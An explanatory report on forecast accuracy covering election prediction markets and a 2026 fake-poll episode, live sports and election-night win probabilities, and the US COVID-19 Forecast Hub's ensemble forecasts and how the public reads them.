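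In the best-documented case, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor on the eve of the August vote, but David Crowley beat her. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, notes that the polls had also favoured Hong, so the traders probably trusted them too much.

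These claims cover different elections and different distances from the vote:

| Source | Contracts | When the prices date from | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le | Politics, up to the end of 2025 | All distances, strongest from two days out | Favourites priced too low |
| Crane and Strumpf | US general election, 2024 | Last month; last six days for House districts | Markets beat models except in the House |
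| Grigera Naón | Wisconsin primary, 2026 | Eve of the vote | 95% favourite lost |
| Wall Street Journal, in Political Wire | Brazil, Serbia, Wisconsin, 2026 | Not stated | Favourites at up to 90% lost |
| NBC News, in El-Balad | Competitive primaries | Not stated | Bettors too confident in favourites |

The findings can all be true, since favourites could be underpriced in November and overpriced in primaries. Le's data stop before the 2026 primaries, and primaries are harder to forecast than general elections because voters can't rely on party labels and pollsters struggle to predict who will turn out.

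A list of upsets is weak evidence that prediction markets are overconfident. If traders price a hundred favourites at 90%, about ten should lose, and reporters will naturally write about those ten. The Journal's examples would show overconfidence only alongside a count of the 90% favourites who won. The NBC analysis apparently looked at a whole class of races, which is the right approach, but readers need to know how many races it covered and when the prices were recorded to judge its result.

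The primaries show the danger of correcting prices mechanically. Applying Le's slope of 1.48 for political contracts on the last day would have raised Hong's chance from 95% to about 99%.

### A fake poll and the cost of moving a price

Television coverage of prediction-market odds gives people a reason to manipulate them. Fortune (2026) describes the worry that rich partisans who don't mind losing money could bid up their candidate's odds to sway opinion or discourage the other side's supporters from voting.

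Kalshi says other traders cancel out attempts to manipulate its prices, and the arithmetic supports this for a busy market. Suppose someone pushes a contract from 62 to 72 cents with no new information. Anyone who still thinks the probability is 62% can buy the other side for 28 cents, with a 38% chance of being paid a dollar. The expected gain is 10 cents, or about 8.6 after Kalshi's fee. In a large market, thousands of traders would want that trade. In a small one, the total profit available might be $50, so the false price could last for days.

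In the largest suspected case of manipulation in 2024, one trader used several accounts to build a position of more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that someone was manipulating the price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Over the last month before the election, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap came from this trader.

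In August 2026, fake polls tested a small prediction market. Median Strategies, a little-known polling firm, published at least three invented polls in three states, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (2026). One gave Hong a 23-point lead in Wisconsin. Another covered the Los Angeles mayoral race, and the mayor, Karen Bass, shared it as a sign that her campaign was gaining momentum. The firm then admitted the polls were fake and called them a "short-term social experiment" on misinformation, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026).

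Traders hardly reacted to the Wisconsin and Nevada polls. In Los Angeles, a typical trade that week had been under $10. PBS Wisconsin reports that Bass's price on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of the firm's post, and that about twenty Polymarket accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favour. The American Prospect, which followed the prices for longer, reports that they peaked at 67.2 cents on Kalshi and fell when the story collapsed, while on Polymarket they rose from 61 cents the day before the poll to 70 cents four days after its release.

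An honest trader who believed the poll would also have bought, so the price movements don't prove that anyone planned to profit. They suggest that a fake poll can shift a quiet market by a few points, and perhaps by nine. Two or three points matter little to a viewer, but nine would turn a modest favourite into a clear one.

Kalshi bars campaign staff from betting on their own races and says it has blocked dozens of people from trading on inside information, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026). Insider trading would tend to make prices more accurate, which is one reason the fairest market may not give the most accurate forecast.

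### How the odds reached the screen

CBS News announced on 30 September 2026 that it would show live Kalshi prices next to its own polls in its midterm coverage. CNN and CNBC had already made such arrangements with Kalshi, according to Sataua, and Kalshi also has a licence to use the Associated Press's vote counts and race calls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the parent company of the Wall Street Journal has a partnership to show Polymarket's odds in the Journal, which also reported on the markets' misses.

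Vincent says that the exchanges pay the broadcasters, while news organisations normally pay for their own polls, and that CNN doesn't clearly tell viewers this. As an example of CNN's wording, he cites a segment in which Harry Enten, its chief data analyst, gave the "GOP Chance to Hold the House" as 14%. If political prices months ahead are as compressed toward 50% as Le estimates, the chance was nearer 4%. Viewers would be less likely to mistake the price for a measured probability if the caption gave the exchange's name and the price in cents.

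Nate Silver was a paid adviser to Polymarket in 2024 while publishing a competing forecast from his own model. He still criticised the markets, writing that Polymarket's users had become more Trump-leaning and telling CNBC a week before the vote that market prices could "get a little carried away". Even so, readers need to know about the payment, because an exchange gains credibility when a well-known forecaster treats its price as a benchmark.

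Other forecasters objected to the coverage itself. Morris, of FiftyPlusOne, called the uncritical use of market odds "incredibly irresponsible" in CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026). The same article points out that markets give a single probability with no range, and that journalists can't audit a price as they can a pollster's methods. But the headline win probability on a forecaster's page has no range either.

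Defenders think the prices give journalists information they otherwise lack. Dustin Gouker, a gambling analyst, told CJR that markets can supplement forecasts with real-time information, provided reporters explain the caveats. Yglesias uses the prices as a quick check on conventional wisdom, which is otherwise hard to measure. Markets also cover races that modellers skip. In 2024 Kalshi and Polymarket had prices for nine governors' races, and none of the three poll-based models published forecasts for them.

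The exchanges also claim that people are more truthful when they have money at stake, according to a Politico account quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets’ Credibility ‘On the Line’ in Midterms* (2026). Kalshi says people trade on what they think will happen and tell pollsters what they want to happen. But election pollsters mostly ask people how they intend to vote, and forecasters need truthful answers to that question. Traders rely on those answers too, as the Wisconsin primary showed.

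### What the public makes of them

Ipsos surveyed 4,506 American adults for Reuters between 30 September and 5 October 2026, and 60% opposed using prediction markets to bet on elections, while 13% approved. Three-quarters called such markets a form of gambling, and 7% had bet money on one. Kalshi called the poll biased and complained of leading questions about "betting on war". Sataua checked the questionnaire and found that it asked about military actions but didn't contain the word "war". Kalshi also complained that the poll didn't ask how familiar people were with the markets, and Sataua found that this was correct.

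People can disapprove of betting and still believe the odds. Scripps News' *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading* reports a more direct measure of belief, an April 2026 survey of 2,000 registered voters. It found that 56% didn't trust the markets to predict events accurately and 44% did. Trust was higher among young people, at 67% of Generation Z and 57% of Millennials. The survey probably overstates public trust, because its respondents had signed up for online surveys and 19% of them said they had bet on a prediction market, nearly three times the share in the Ipsos poll.

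Neither survey asked people what they take a 62% price to mean. Nathaniel Rakich, a former FiveThirtyEight editor, told CJR that people see a 70% chance and round it up to 100%. But readers in the Pew panel experiment, on average, put the favourite's chance well below the forecast. Market odds might produce either error, because viewers who think of them as gambling may discount them, while those who think that traders know something may give them extra weight.

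Some people treat market odds as a promise, or find it useful to pretend to. In June 2026 the Republican Spencer Pratt lost the Los Angeles mayoral primary after market odds had favoured him to reach the general election. Right-wing influencers presented the odds as evidence of fraud, some in posts labelled "paid partnership", according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). Emerson Brooking, a disinformation researcher quoted by LAist, said that an influencer whom a market pays to promote its odds has more to gain from alleging fraud than from admitting that the market was wrong.

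Even if the odds were perfect, some favourites would lose, so a favourite's loss does not show fraud. With contracts on thousands of midterm outcomes, there will always be such losses for people alleging fraud to cite. Election officials have to deal with the accusations anyway. Jared DeMarinis, who runs Maryland's elections, said the money involved had "put more gasoline" on attacks his staff already faced, and he is prohibiting poll workers from placing election bets.

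Both exchanges acted against some of the paid posts. Before the midterms, Kalshi sent its partners a memo forbidding them to question official results, and threatened to drop anyone who alleged a rigged election without evidence. The rule applies only to people Kalshi pays, so anyone else can still post a screenshot of the odds.

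## Live win probabilities in sport and on election night

Prediction-market prices move during an event as traders react to it. Sports broadcasters publish win probabilities that move similarly but come from a model, which recalculates each team's chance of winning after every play. The American network ESPN posts these probabilities during games and graphs them as a line that ends at 100% for the winner. Newsrooms use similar models on election night, updating them as votes are counted.

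### From score and clock to a probability

A live model needs the score, the time left and some measure of how strong the teams are. In 1994 the statistician Hal Stern put these into a formula for basketball, which Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, give as an example of the simplest kind of model:

P = Φ((L + rμ) / (σ√r))

L is the team's lead, r is the fraction of the game still to play, μ is the team's expected winning margin over a full game, and σ is the standard deviation of that margin. Φ and the bracket work as they do in the formula for election forecasts.

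When two evenly matched teams play in the National Football League (NFL), where σ is about 13.5 points, a team that leads by 7 at half-time has a 77% chance of winning. With five minutes left, the same lead gives a 96% chance, because the score has little time to change. If the leading team is also 4 points better over a full game, its half-time chance rises to 83%, but its chance with five minutes left rises by less than one percentage point.

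The formula ignores who has the ball and where. *The P-F-R Win Probability Model* explains that the statistics site Pro-Football-Reference corrects for this by adding to the lead the average number of points that teams score from the current position. This method becomes inaccurate near the end of a game. Teams 20 yards from the goal line score 4.24 points on average, so the method treats a team there that is 2 points behind as if it were ahead. With ten seconds left, though, its chance of winning is about its chance of kicking a field goal. The site therefore uses another model for the last five minutes.

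Other analysts fit a model to past games, because many positions are too rare to estimate a team's chances by counting how often teams in the same position won. *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (2016) found that in seven seasons of professional basketball the home team had trailed by 18 points after five minutes only once, and had won that game. Raw counts would therefore give a home team in that position a 100% chance of winning. Fitted models avoid this by assuming that similar positions have similar chances.

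ESPN keeps its football model private. The analyst Brian Burke built its predecessor, and *NFL Win Probability* (2021) lists the inputs of his early version as the score difference, time remaining, field position, down (how many attempts the team has left) and yards to go (how far it must advance). That version started every game at 50%. The statisticians Lock and Nettleton later added the bookmakers' point spread as a measure of team strength.

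### Atlanta's 99.6%

The best-known reversal of a live win probability came in Super Bowl LI, the NFL championship game of February 2017. The Atlanta Falcons led the New England Patriots 28–3 in the third quarter and lost 34–28 in overtime. The table compares ESPN's live figures with those from the simple formula, assuming the teams were equally strong.

| Time left | Atlanta–New England | ESPN's figure for Atlanta | Simple formula |
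|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 in the third quarter | 28–3 | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| 2:06 in the third quarter | 28–9 | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 9:44 in the fourth quarter | 28–12 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Under a minute in the fourth quarter | 28–28 | 50% | 50% |

The first figure comes from theScore's *Falcons blew 98 percent odds of winning Super Bowl LI* (2017), the second from The Washington Times (2017) and the last two from the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine. Atlanta's highest reported figure on ESPN was 99.6%, which came after New England had scored nine points in reply. The lead was smaller by then, but less time remained, and New England needed two touchdowns with a two-point conversion after each to draw level. CBS Sports' *Patriots pulled off a comeback that had almost never been done* dates New England's 0.4% to the moment Atlanta went 28–3 up, which is probably too early, since ESPN's live figure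 for New England was still 3.6% then.

Other models gave New England an even lower chance. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Pro-Football-Reference had Atlanta at 99.9% with 6:04 left in the third quarter. On a graph, both that forecast and ESPN's from less than three minutes earlier look like a near-certain Atlanta win, but ESPN's 3.6% for New England was one chance in 28 and Pro-Football-Reference's 0.1% was one in a thousand.

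Past games weren't enough to show which was closer. CBS Sports cites NFL research that about 0.2% of teams trailing by 25 points or more have come back to win, but that count includes weak teams and teams that fell behind late. The Ringer's *The Real Super Bowl Loser?* (2017) notes that a team had trailed by 25 in only 12 games that season.

Many viewers thought the result discredited the win probabilities. Chris Chase, a columnist for Fox News, called them nonsense that didn't account for Tom Brady, New England's quarterback. Mike Kania of Sports Reference, which runs Pro-Football-Reference, told The Ringer that 28–3 was "still a very, very safe lead". Burke rightly refused to "fudge" his formula over one game. He complained that people used the model as a "trivia generator", though he had built it to help teams make decisions.

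### Why some losers must reach 99%

A sound live probability has no predictable drift. A forecaster who says 60% but expects the figure to average 65% in ten minutes should say 65% now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* applies the same standard to campaign forecasts. The property determines how often eventual losers should have had a high probability of winning at some point.

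Take 1,000 games between two equal teams, A and B, so that A wins 500. Let R be the number of games in which A's live probability reaches 90% at some point. If the forecasts are right, A wins 90% of those games. They also include all of A's wins, because A's figure has to pass 90% on its way to 100%. So

0.9 × R = 500, which makes R about 556.

A wins 500 of the 556 games in which its win probability reaches 90% and loses the other 56. The same goes for B, so in about 111 games out of 1,000, or 11%, the eventual loser had a 90% win probability at some point.

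For any threshold x, a team that starts with a probability p reaches x in p/x of its games and wins p of them. It reaches x and then loses in

p/x − p = p × (1 − x)/x

of games. The opponent starts at 1 − p, so it adds (1 − p) × (1 − x)/x, and the total is (1 − x)/x. The starting odds cancel out, provided that neither team starts above x. The last column applies the result to a 285-game NFL season, playoffs included.

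| Loser's highest win probability | Share of games, at most | Games per season |
|---|---|---|
| 67% or more | 50% | 142 |
| 75% or more | 33% | 95 |
| 90% or more | 11% | 32 |
| 95% or more | 5.3% | 15 |
| 99% or more | 1.0% | 3 |
| 99.6% or more | 0.4% | 1 |

These are upper limits because real probabilities jump. A touchdown can move a team from 85% to 96%, and a team at 96% loses less often than one at exactly 90%. A last-second score can also take the winner from 60% straight to 100%.

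A collapse like Atlanta's should therefore happen in about one NFL game a year. By the same arithmetic, it should happen in only about one Super Bowl in 250.

Pipping and Wyner (2025), in *A Paradox of Blown Leads*, tested the idea on 645 NFL games between evenly matched teams. In half of them, the losing team's win probability had reached at least 67%, almost exactly as the formula implies. They also discuss the Philadelphia Eagles, who lost the 2023 Super Bowl after their win probability peaked at 78.4%. The loser peaks at least that high in up to 27.6% of games. This is more than 21.6%, the chance of losing from one particular moment when a team's win probability is 78.4%.

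### Checking ESPN's numbers

The formula can also be used to test a published model, since a model must be too confident if too many of the teams it rates near-certain to win go on to lose. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) applied the formula to ESPN's win probabilities for 1,848 NFL games and 8,276 games in the National Basketball Association (NBA) from 2018 to 2024. It also compared how often teams lost after their win probability first reached a threshold with how often ESPN's number implied they would.

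| League and threshold | Losses ESPN's figure implied | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|
| NFL, 90% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| NFL, 95% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| NFL, 99% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| NBA, 90% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| NBA, 95% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| NBA, 99% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The NBA figures are too high at all three thresholds, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. In the NFL, the overall test detected no problem, and the gaps at 90% and 95% could be due to chance. The gap at 99% is harder to attribute to chance, because about 27 teams lost after reaching that threshold, when ESPN's figures implied about nine. This is one result among several, but fans quote the 99% figures more than any others.

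Calibration tests usually compare forecasts at fixed times with results. Earlier researchers had found the NBA model broadly calibrated on such tests, and Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's own fixed-time check found only scattered faults late in games. One possible explanation is that the probability moves slightly too far after each basket. These errors cancel out at any fixed minute, but a team will tend to first reach 95% when the error is upward. The data can't confirm this, and faults in how ESPN publishes the numbers may contribute. In 16 NBA games, the feed showed 100% for the team that went on to lose.

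An earlier complaint about Pro-Football-Reference's win probabilities is weaker than it sounds. Konstantinos Pelechrinis of the University of Pittsburgh told The Ringer that he had found 50 games in the 2016 season in which the site gave a team a 98% chance, and that those teams won only 80% of them. But in most games the winner passes 98% well before the end, so a full season should include far more than 50 such games. If those ten losing teams were the only ones to lose after reaching 98% in the season's 267 games, that would be about twice the five or so losses expected from the formula.

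For pre-game figures, *Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models* (2025) found that ESPN's starting probabilities matched results closely.

### Many plays, one result

Brill and colleagues describe an NFL database of 229,635 plays from only 4,101 games. Every play in a game shares the same final result, so fifty plays from one Atlanta defeat are not fifty independent observations of how often leads hold.

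To measure how much this reduces accuracy, they invented a simplified football in which the ball moves one step left or right at random and each game lasts 56 plays. They could calculate the true win probability at every moment of this game, which nobody can do for real football. They then trained a standard machine-learning model on simulated games and compared its estimates with the true probabilities. With 4,101 games, the model was only as accurate as one trained on 56% as many plays, each from a separate game. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%.

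Teams pass more than they used to, as Keith Goldner of the site numberFire told The Ringer, so data from old seasons may mislead analysts. But dropping those seasons leaves fewer independent results.

The estimates were also less certain than common methods suggested. The usual 90% intervals were 2.7 percentage points wide and contained the true probability only 60% of the time. They had to average 6.3 points wide to contain it 90% of the time. Brill and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in real football, which is far more complicated. During the Super Bowl, ESPN's posts gave Atlanta's chance to a tenth of a percentage point.

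A single game is also weak evidence of which model is better. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) compares ESPN's model with a free one, Open Source Football, on the 2018 Super Bowl. ESPN's model had a much better average Brier score over the game, 0.123 against 0.192. But the paper's betting-based measure gave ESPN's model 53.8% credibility and Open Source Football 46.2%, a more sensible gap for one result.

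A live model's starting probability is uncertain too. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) forecast the tournament's matches from the history of each team's Elo rating, a score that rises with wins and falls with defeats. One version of its model gave Bosnia a 50% chance of beating Qatar, and another gave it 35%. Live models that started from these two pre-match forecasts would still differ by about 15 points in the first minute.

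Draws change the arithmetic of lost leads in football of this kind. The first version gave Brazil a 40.3% chance of beating Morocco, Morocco a 31.1% chance of beating Brazil, and a draw 28.6%. The chance that either team would reach 90% and then fail to win is at most

(0.403 + 0.311) × 0.1/0.9 = 7.9%,

compared with 11% in a sport without draws.

### Election night and the 2018 error

On election night, the uncounted votes play the role that the remaining time plays in sport. Forecasting is harder, though, because votes don't come in random order. If postal ballots lean Democratic and officials count them last, a Republican lead will predictably shrink, and a sound win probability has to allow for that from the start.

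FiveThirtyEight's live model misread early results in the 2018 midterms. That morning the site had given Democrats an 87.5% chance of winning the House of Representatives, according to Mediaite's *Nate Silver Calls Timeout on Election Forecast as 538 Model Moves Drastically* (2018). At around 8:15 p.m. the live forecast gave Republicans a 60% chance. Westwood and colleagues blame biased inferences from partial counts. Nathaniel Rakich, then at FiveThirtyEight, called the model "too aggressive" that night, in a post quoted in *Newest Poll Model Triples Chances of GOP Keeping House* (2018) by The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. Republicans had won a group of districts that already leaned their way, many of them in Florida, before Democrats had a chance to win similar districts of their own, and the model treated the order of these results as evidence about the final outcome.

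The forecast was unsound because people who knew where votes came in first could tell which way it would move next. FiveThirtyEight changed the model that evening to wait for projected winners. The size of the swing alone doesn't prove a fault, because by the martingale argument a party that starts at 12.5% should reach 60% on up to 21% of such nights (0.125/0.6).

The live probability may already have affected financial markets by then. The Republicans' chance of winning the House rose above 50% on PredictIt, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Financial experts cited by Westwood and colleagues thought traders expected more inflation under a Republican House. The bonds were trading only in Britain, where it was one in the morning, and little else was happening in the United States. The timing suggests a link, but traders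 could see the same early counts and may have misread them on their own. The Democrats' chance on PredictIt was 97% by 11 p.m., according to The Block's *Auguring the 2018 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2018), and they won the House.

### The needle

The New York Times shows its live election forecast as a needle on a dial. In 2016 the paper's pre-election model gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning, but as votes came in the needle trembled and moved towards Donald Trump. CJR's *Forecasting the midterms* (2018) describes how shocked social media users made the needle a symbol of all the forecasts that had made a Clinton win seem certain.

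That criticism was unfair, because the needle was correcting the earlier forecast. Readers who trusted it learned of Trump's likely victory sooner than those who held on to the 85%. The complaint about its jitter is more reasonable, because constant movement makes it hard to tell new information from noise.

In 2018 the New York Times stopped publishing a pre-election win probability. Amanda Cox, who edited its data section, said of reducing the polls to one number, "I still don't know how to do it." But the paper brought back the needle, with one for the House and one for the Senate, to help readers put early results from scattered districts in context. Its article *What Is the Needle?* (2018) described the needle as one way to follow the results and said the paper would turn it on only after counting had begun. Waiting is a sensible precaution against the kind of mistake FiveThirtyEight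 made on election night.

### A dashboard for the 2024 count

In 2020 the count in Pennsylvania shifted late towards Joe Biden as officials reported postal ballots, and many people took the shift as a sign of fraud. In *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a results page they designed to prepare viewers for such shifts and ran with real Associated Press counts during the 2024 presidential election.

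The page covered the seven swing states. A large progress bar showed how much of the vote officials had counted, and a pie chart for each county included a slice for the votes still to come. Some viewers also saw live forecasts, which showed possible paths for each candidate's vote share over the next week but gave no win probability. A new path appeared every two seconds, over shaded bands that covered 50%, 85% and 95% of outcomes. The model was based on the number, size and timing of the vote batches that each county reported in past elections. It updated every ten minutes if new votes had come in.

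The researchers randomly assigned 795 people to a version with the forecasts, short written explanations of why counts shift, both or neither. Of these, 308 looked at a state's results during the count. The analysis covers the 167 who also answered a survey that night or the next day.

Live forecasts raised confidence that officials were counting votes accurately by an estimated 0.43 points on a six-point scale (95% interval −0.03 to 0.90). They lowered belief in evidence of fraud by 0.60 points (0.10 to 1.09). The written explanations had no clear effect on either. The researchers have good reason to call these results exploratory, because dropout left four in five recruits out of the analysis, and a slightly larger share of those who stayed had seen the plainest version.

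Who was winning mattered more than the design. Confidence rose by 1.04 points among people who leaned Republican and fell by 0.54 points among those who leaned Democratic.

The election also didn't test the page in the situation it was built for, because the count was quick and Trump's lead held. The forecasts mostly worked well, although an hour after polls closed they wrongly pointed to a Harris win in Pennsylvania. People rated their trustworthiness at 4.5 to 5 out of 6, but several of the 16 people the researchers interviewed afterwards had found them of little use. Early in the evening the bands were too wide to be informative, and later the counts had already made the winner obvious. One interviewee said the early forecasts were "like tossing a coin", which was correct given the data the model had at the time.

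## The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub: one forecast from many models

Epidemic forecasters learn within a few weeks how good a forecast was and can try again. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested forecasts this way on a larger scale than in any earlier epidemic. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in early April 2020 with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Universities, companies, government bodies and private individuals submitted forecasts every week. By May 2022 the Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

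Teams forecast reported deaths, hospital admissions and, from July 2020, cases, mostly one to four weeks ahead. Each week the Hub combined the submissions into one ensemble forecast, which the CDC put on its website. The Hub asked teams to allow for everything that might change over the forecast period, including government policy and people's behaviour, but most models used narrower assumptions.

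### The median of the models

Teams submitted each forecast as a set of quantiles. If the 25% quantile for next week's deaths is 90, the forecaster sees a 25% chance of 90 deaths or fewer. Death forecasts had 23 quantiles, running from 1% to 99%, and case forecasts had seven. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of the 95% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time.

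The Hub lined up all the models' values for one quantile, took the median, and then did the same for the next quantile. Here is an invented example with three models of weekly deaths in one state:

| Quantile | Model A | Model B | Model C | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 70 | 50 | 400 | 70 | 173 |
| 25% | 90 | 95 | 700 | 95 | 295 |
| 50% | 100 | 120 | 1,000 | 120 | 407 |
| 75% | 110 | 150 | 1,400 | 150 | 553 |
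| 97.5% | 130 | 220 | 2,500 | 220 | 950 |

Model C's forecast is far too high, and it pulls the mean well above the other two models' forecasts. The median depends only on which side of the others Model C's forecast falls, so it would be the same if C had forecast ten times as many deaths.

In February 2021 Ohio reported a large backlog of old deaths in one week, and some models gave forecasts many times higher than others. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) found in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that the mean and the median of the models' forecasts usually scored about the same, but that the mean occasionally failed badly, as it did that week. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020.

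The median forecast also has a weakness, which is that it doesn't widen when the models disagree. Suppose three models give 95% intervals of 90 to 110, 140 to 160 and 190 to 210 deaths. The ensemble's interval is 140 to 160, as narrow as each of theirs. If each model is equally likely to be right, that interval will contain the outcome only about a third of the time. Ray and colleagues point out that pooling the models' whole distributions would give a wider forecast here. But pooling would also include Model C's forecast, so someone would have to screen out extreme forecasts first. That could remove a correct forecast, because when an epidemic takes off, the one or two models that look extreme are sometimes right.

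Combining models doesn't correct a mistaken assumption that they all share. If every model assumes that people will go on mixing as they do now, all of them will miss the fall in infections when people start staying at home, and their agreement will make the forecast look reliable. Election ensembles have the same problem when their models rely on the same flawed polls. Including near-duplicate models makes the problem worse, because five models based on one idea can outweigh two based on different ideas.

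An obvious improvement is to give better models more weight. Ray and colleagues set each model's weight in proportion to

exp(−θ × recent error),

where the error covers the previous 12 weeks and is measured so that a naive baseline forecast scores 1. At θ = 0 all models count equally. At θ = 2, a model with an error of 0.6 gets 2.2 times the weight of one with an error of 1. This worked well for deaths, and the Hub adopted it for them in November 2021.

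Weighting models by their past performance often backfired for case forecasts. In July 2021 a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one to forecast the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, so the weighting scheme gave it more weight. A few weeks later, as the wave began to recede, the model had the worst score of all because it was still forecasting growth. In January 2022 the Hub capped any single model's weight at 30% in its weighted ensembles.

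### How good the death forecasts were

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models over the 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. They used the weighted interval score, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains for the Hub's format. For one interval the score is

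width + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside),

where α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allowed for, so 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% one. Lower is better. If the 50% interval is 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. (The paper uses this example but labels the penalty as one for forecasting too low, when the forecast was too high.) A wider interval of 25 to 75 would have scored 50, which is better. Had 50 people died, though, the narrow interval would have scored 20 and the wide one still 50.

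The full score is a weighted combination of the scores for each interval, plus a term for the error of the central estimate. As with the Brier score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

Cramer and colleagues expressed each model's score relative to a baseline that takes last week's deaths as its central estimate for the coming weeks, with a range based on past weekly changes. These are the Hub's ensemble, the baseline and four of the other models:

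| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 25% | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |

The ensemble was the most accurate model, with 39% less error than the baseline. It was only slightly better than the best single models, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which models those would be. It was also the most consistent, and the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of the outcomes it forecast but made the single best forecast less often than any other model, as one would expect of a median, which falls in the middle of the forecasts it combines.

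The baseline's intervals were nearly as reliable as the ensemble's, so the ensemble's advantage came mostly from narrower intervals and a better central estimate. Most of the other models were overconfident.

The coverage rates in the table pool forecasts made one, two, three and four weeks ahead. Cramer and colleagues report that coverage changed little between one and four weeks for most models. Forecast error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one, but the intervals widened roughly in proportion.

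The 90% figure for the 79 weeks also averages quiet periods with dangerous ones. Models generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. During some waves, including ones in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained it at least 95% of the time, but only because they were very wide.

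### Why the case forecasts came down

The CDC first posted ensemble forecasts of cases in August 2020 and stopped in December 2021. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined 9.7 million submitted forecasts. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for the states contained the reported number less than half the time, even one week ahead. The same happened at the start of the Delta and Omicron waves. In the last set of forecasts that the CDC posted, most locations' case numbers fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.

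Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by some weeks, so a model can use a rise in cases to predict a rise in deaths. Cases have no comparable early signal. Researchers tried internet searches, medical claims and online surveys, which helped a little, and wastewater, which gave mixed results.

Without an early signal, many models extended the recent trend, which fails when the trend turns. Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases, and found that models were most likely to forecast an increase at the peak. Taking the median probably made the combined forecast worse at the start of a wave, since the few models that predict the wave early have little effect on the median until about half of the models predict it.

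When cases were rising or falling fast, most teams did worse than the naive baseline, which forecast no change but had wider uncertainty ranges. One model, LNQ-ens1, had better coverage than the Hub's ensemble at every scale, from the nation down to counties. But its team stopped submitting in June 2021, so it was not tested on the Delta or Omicron waves.

The CDC was reasonable to take the forecasts down, because someone looking at a 95% interval on a government website could not have known that such intervals had recently missed the actual number of cases half the time. The agency could instead have widened the intervals, but intervals wide enough to allow for Omicron would in most weeks have included both a collapse and a surge in cases, a forecast that is accurate but hard to act on.

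### One line, a few lines or all of them

An aggregator with dozens of forecasts can show the public the combined forecast, all the individual ones, or a selection. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, showed 2,549 people 34 kinds of chart from the CDC's website, all drawn from the same death data. The charts that most consistently raised people's sense of risk showed either all 35 models or six that an expert had picked.

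A second set of experiments measured trust. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, drew the Hub's forecasts of US deaths from 13 November 2021 as a single median line, as lines from two to fifteen models, and as a median with a 95% interval. Participants rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. The chart with the 95% interval scored highest in both main experiments, and the table shows how many points lower the other charts scored.

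| Chart | First experiment (200 people) | Second experiment (99 people, lines closer together) |
|---|---|---|
| Single median line | −10.5 | −9.1 |
| 2 models | −35.9 | −21.6 |
| 7 models | −23.2 | −11.7 |
| 9 models | −19.5 | −13.6 |
| 15 models | −18.6 | −19.5 |

In the first experiment, trust rose with the number of models and levelled off somewhere between six and nine. In the second, it peaked at seven models and was about 8 points lower at fifteen, probably because the lines overlapped. Only 29% of people could count the fifteen lines to within one. About 14% of readers said that more models made a chart more trustworthy, and 6% said they made it less trustworthy, some because the lines made the researchers seem to disagree.

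People trusted the charts showing a single line or an interval most. But when asked whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks, those who saw these charts were among the least likely to say "fall". Deaths fell by 32%. This evidence is limited because everyone was judging the same two weeks. If deaths had risen, the charts with many lines might have done worst.

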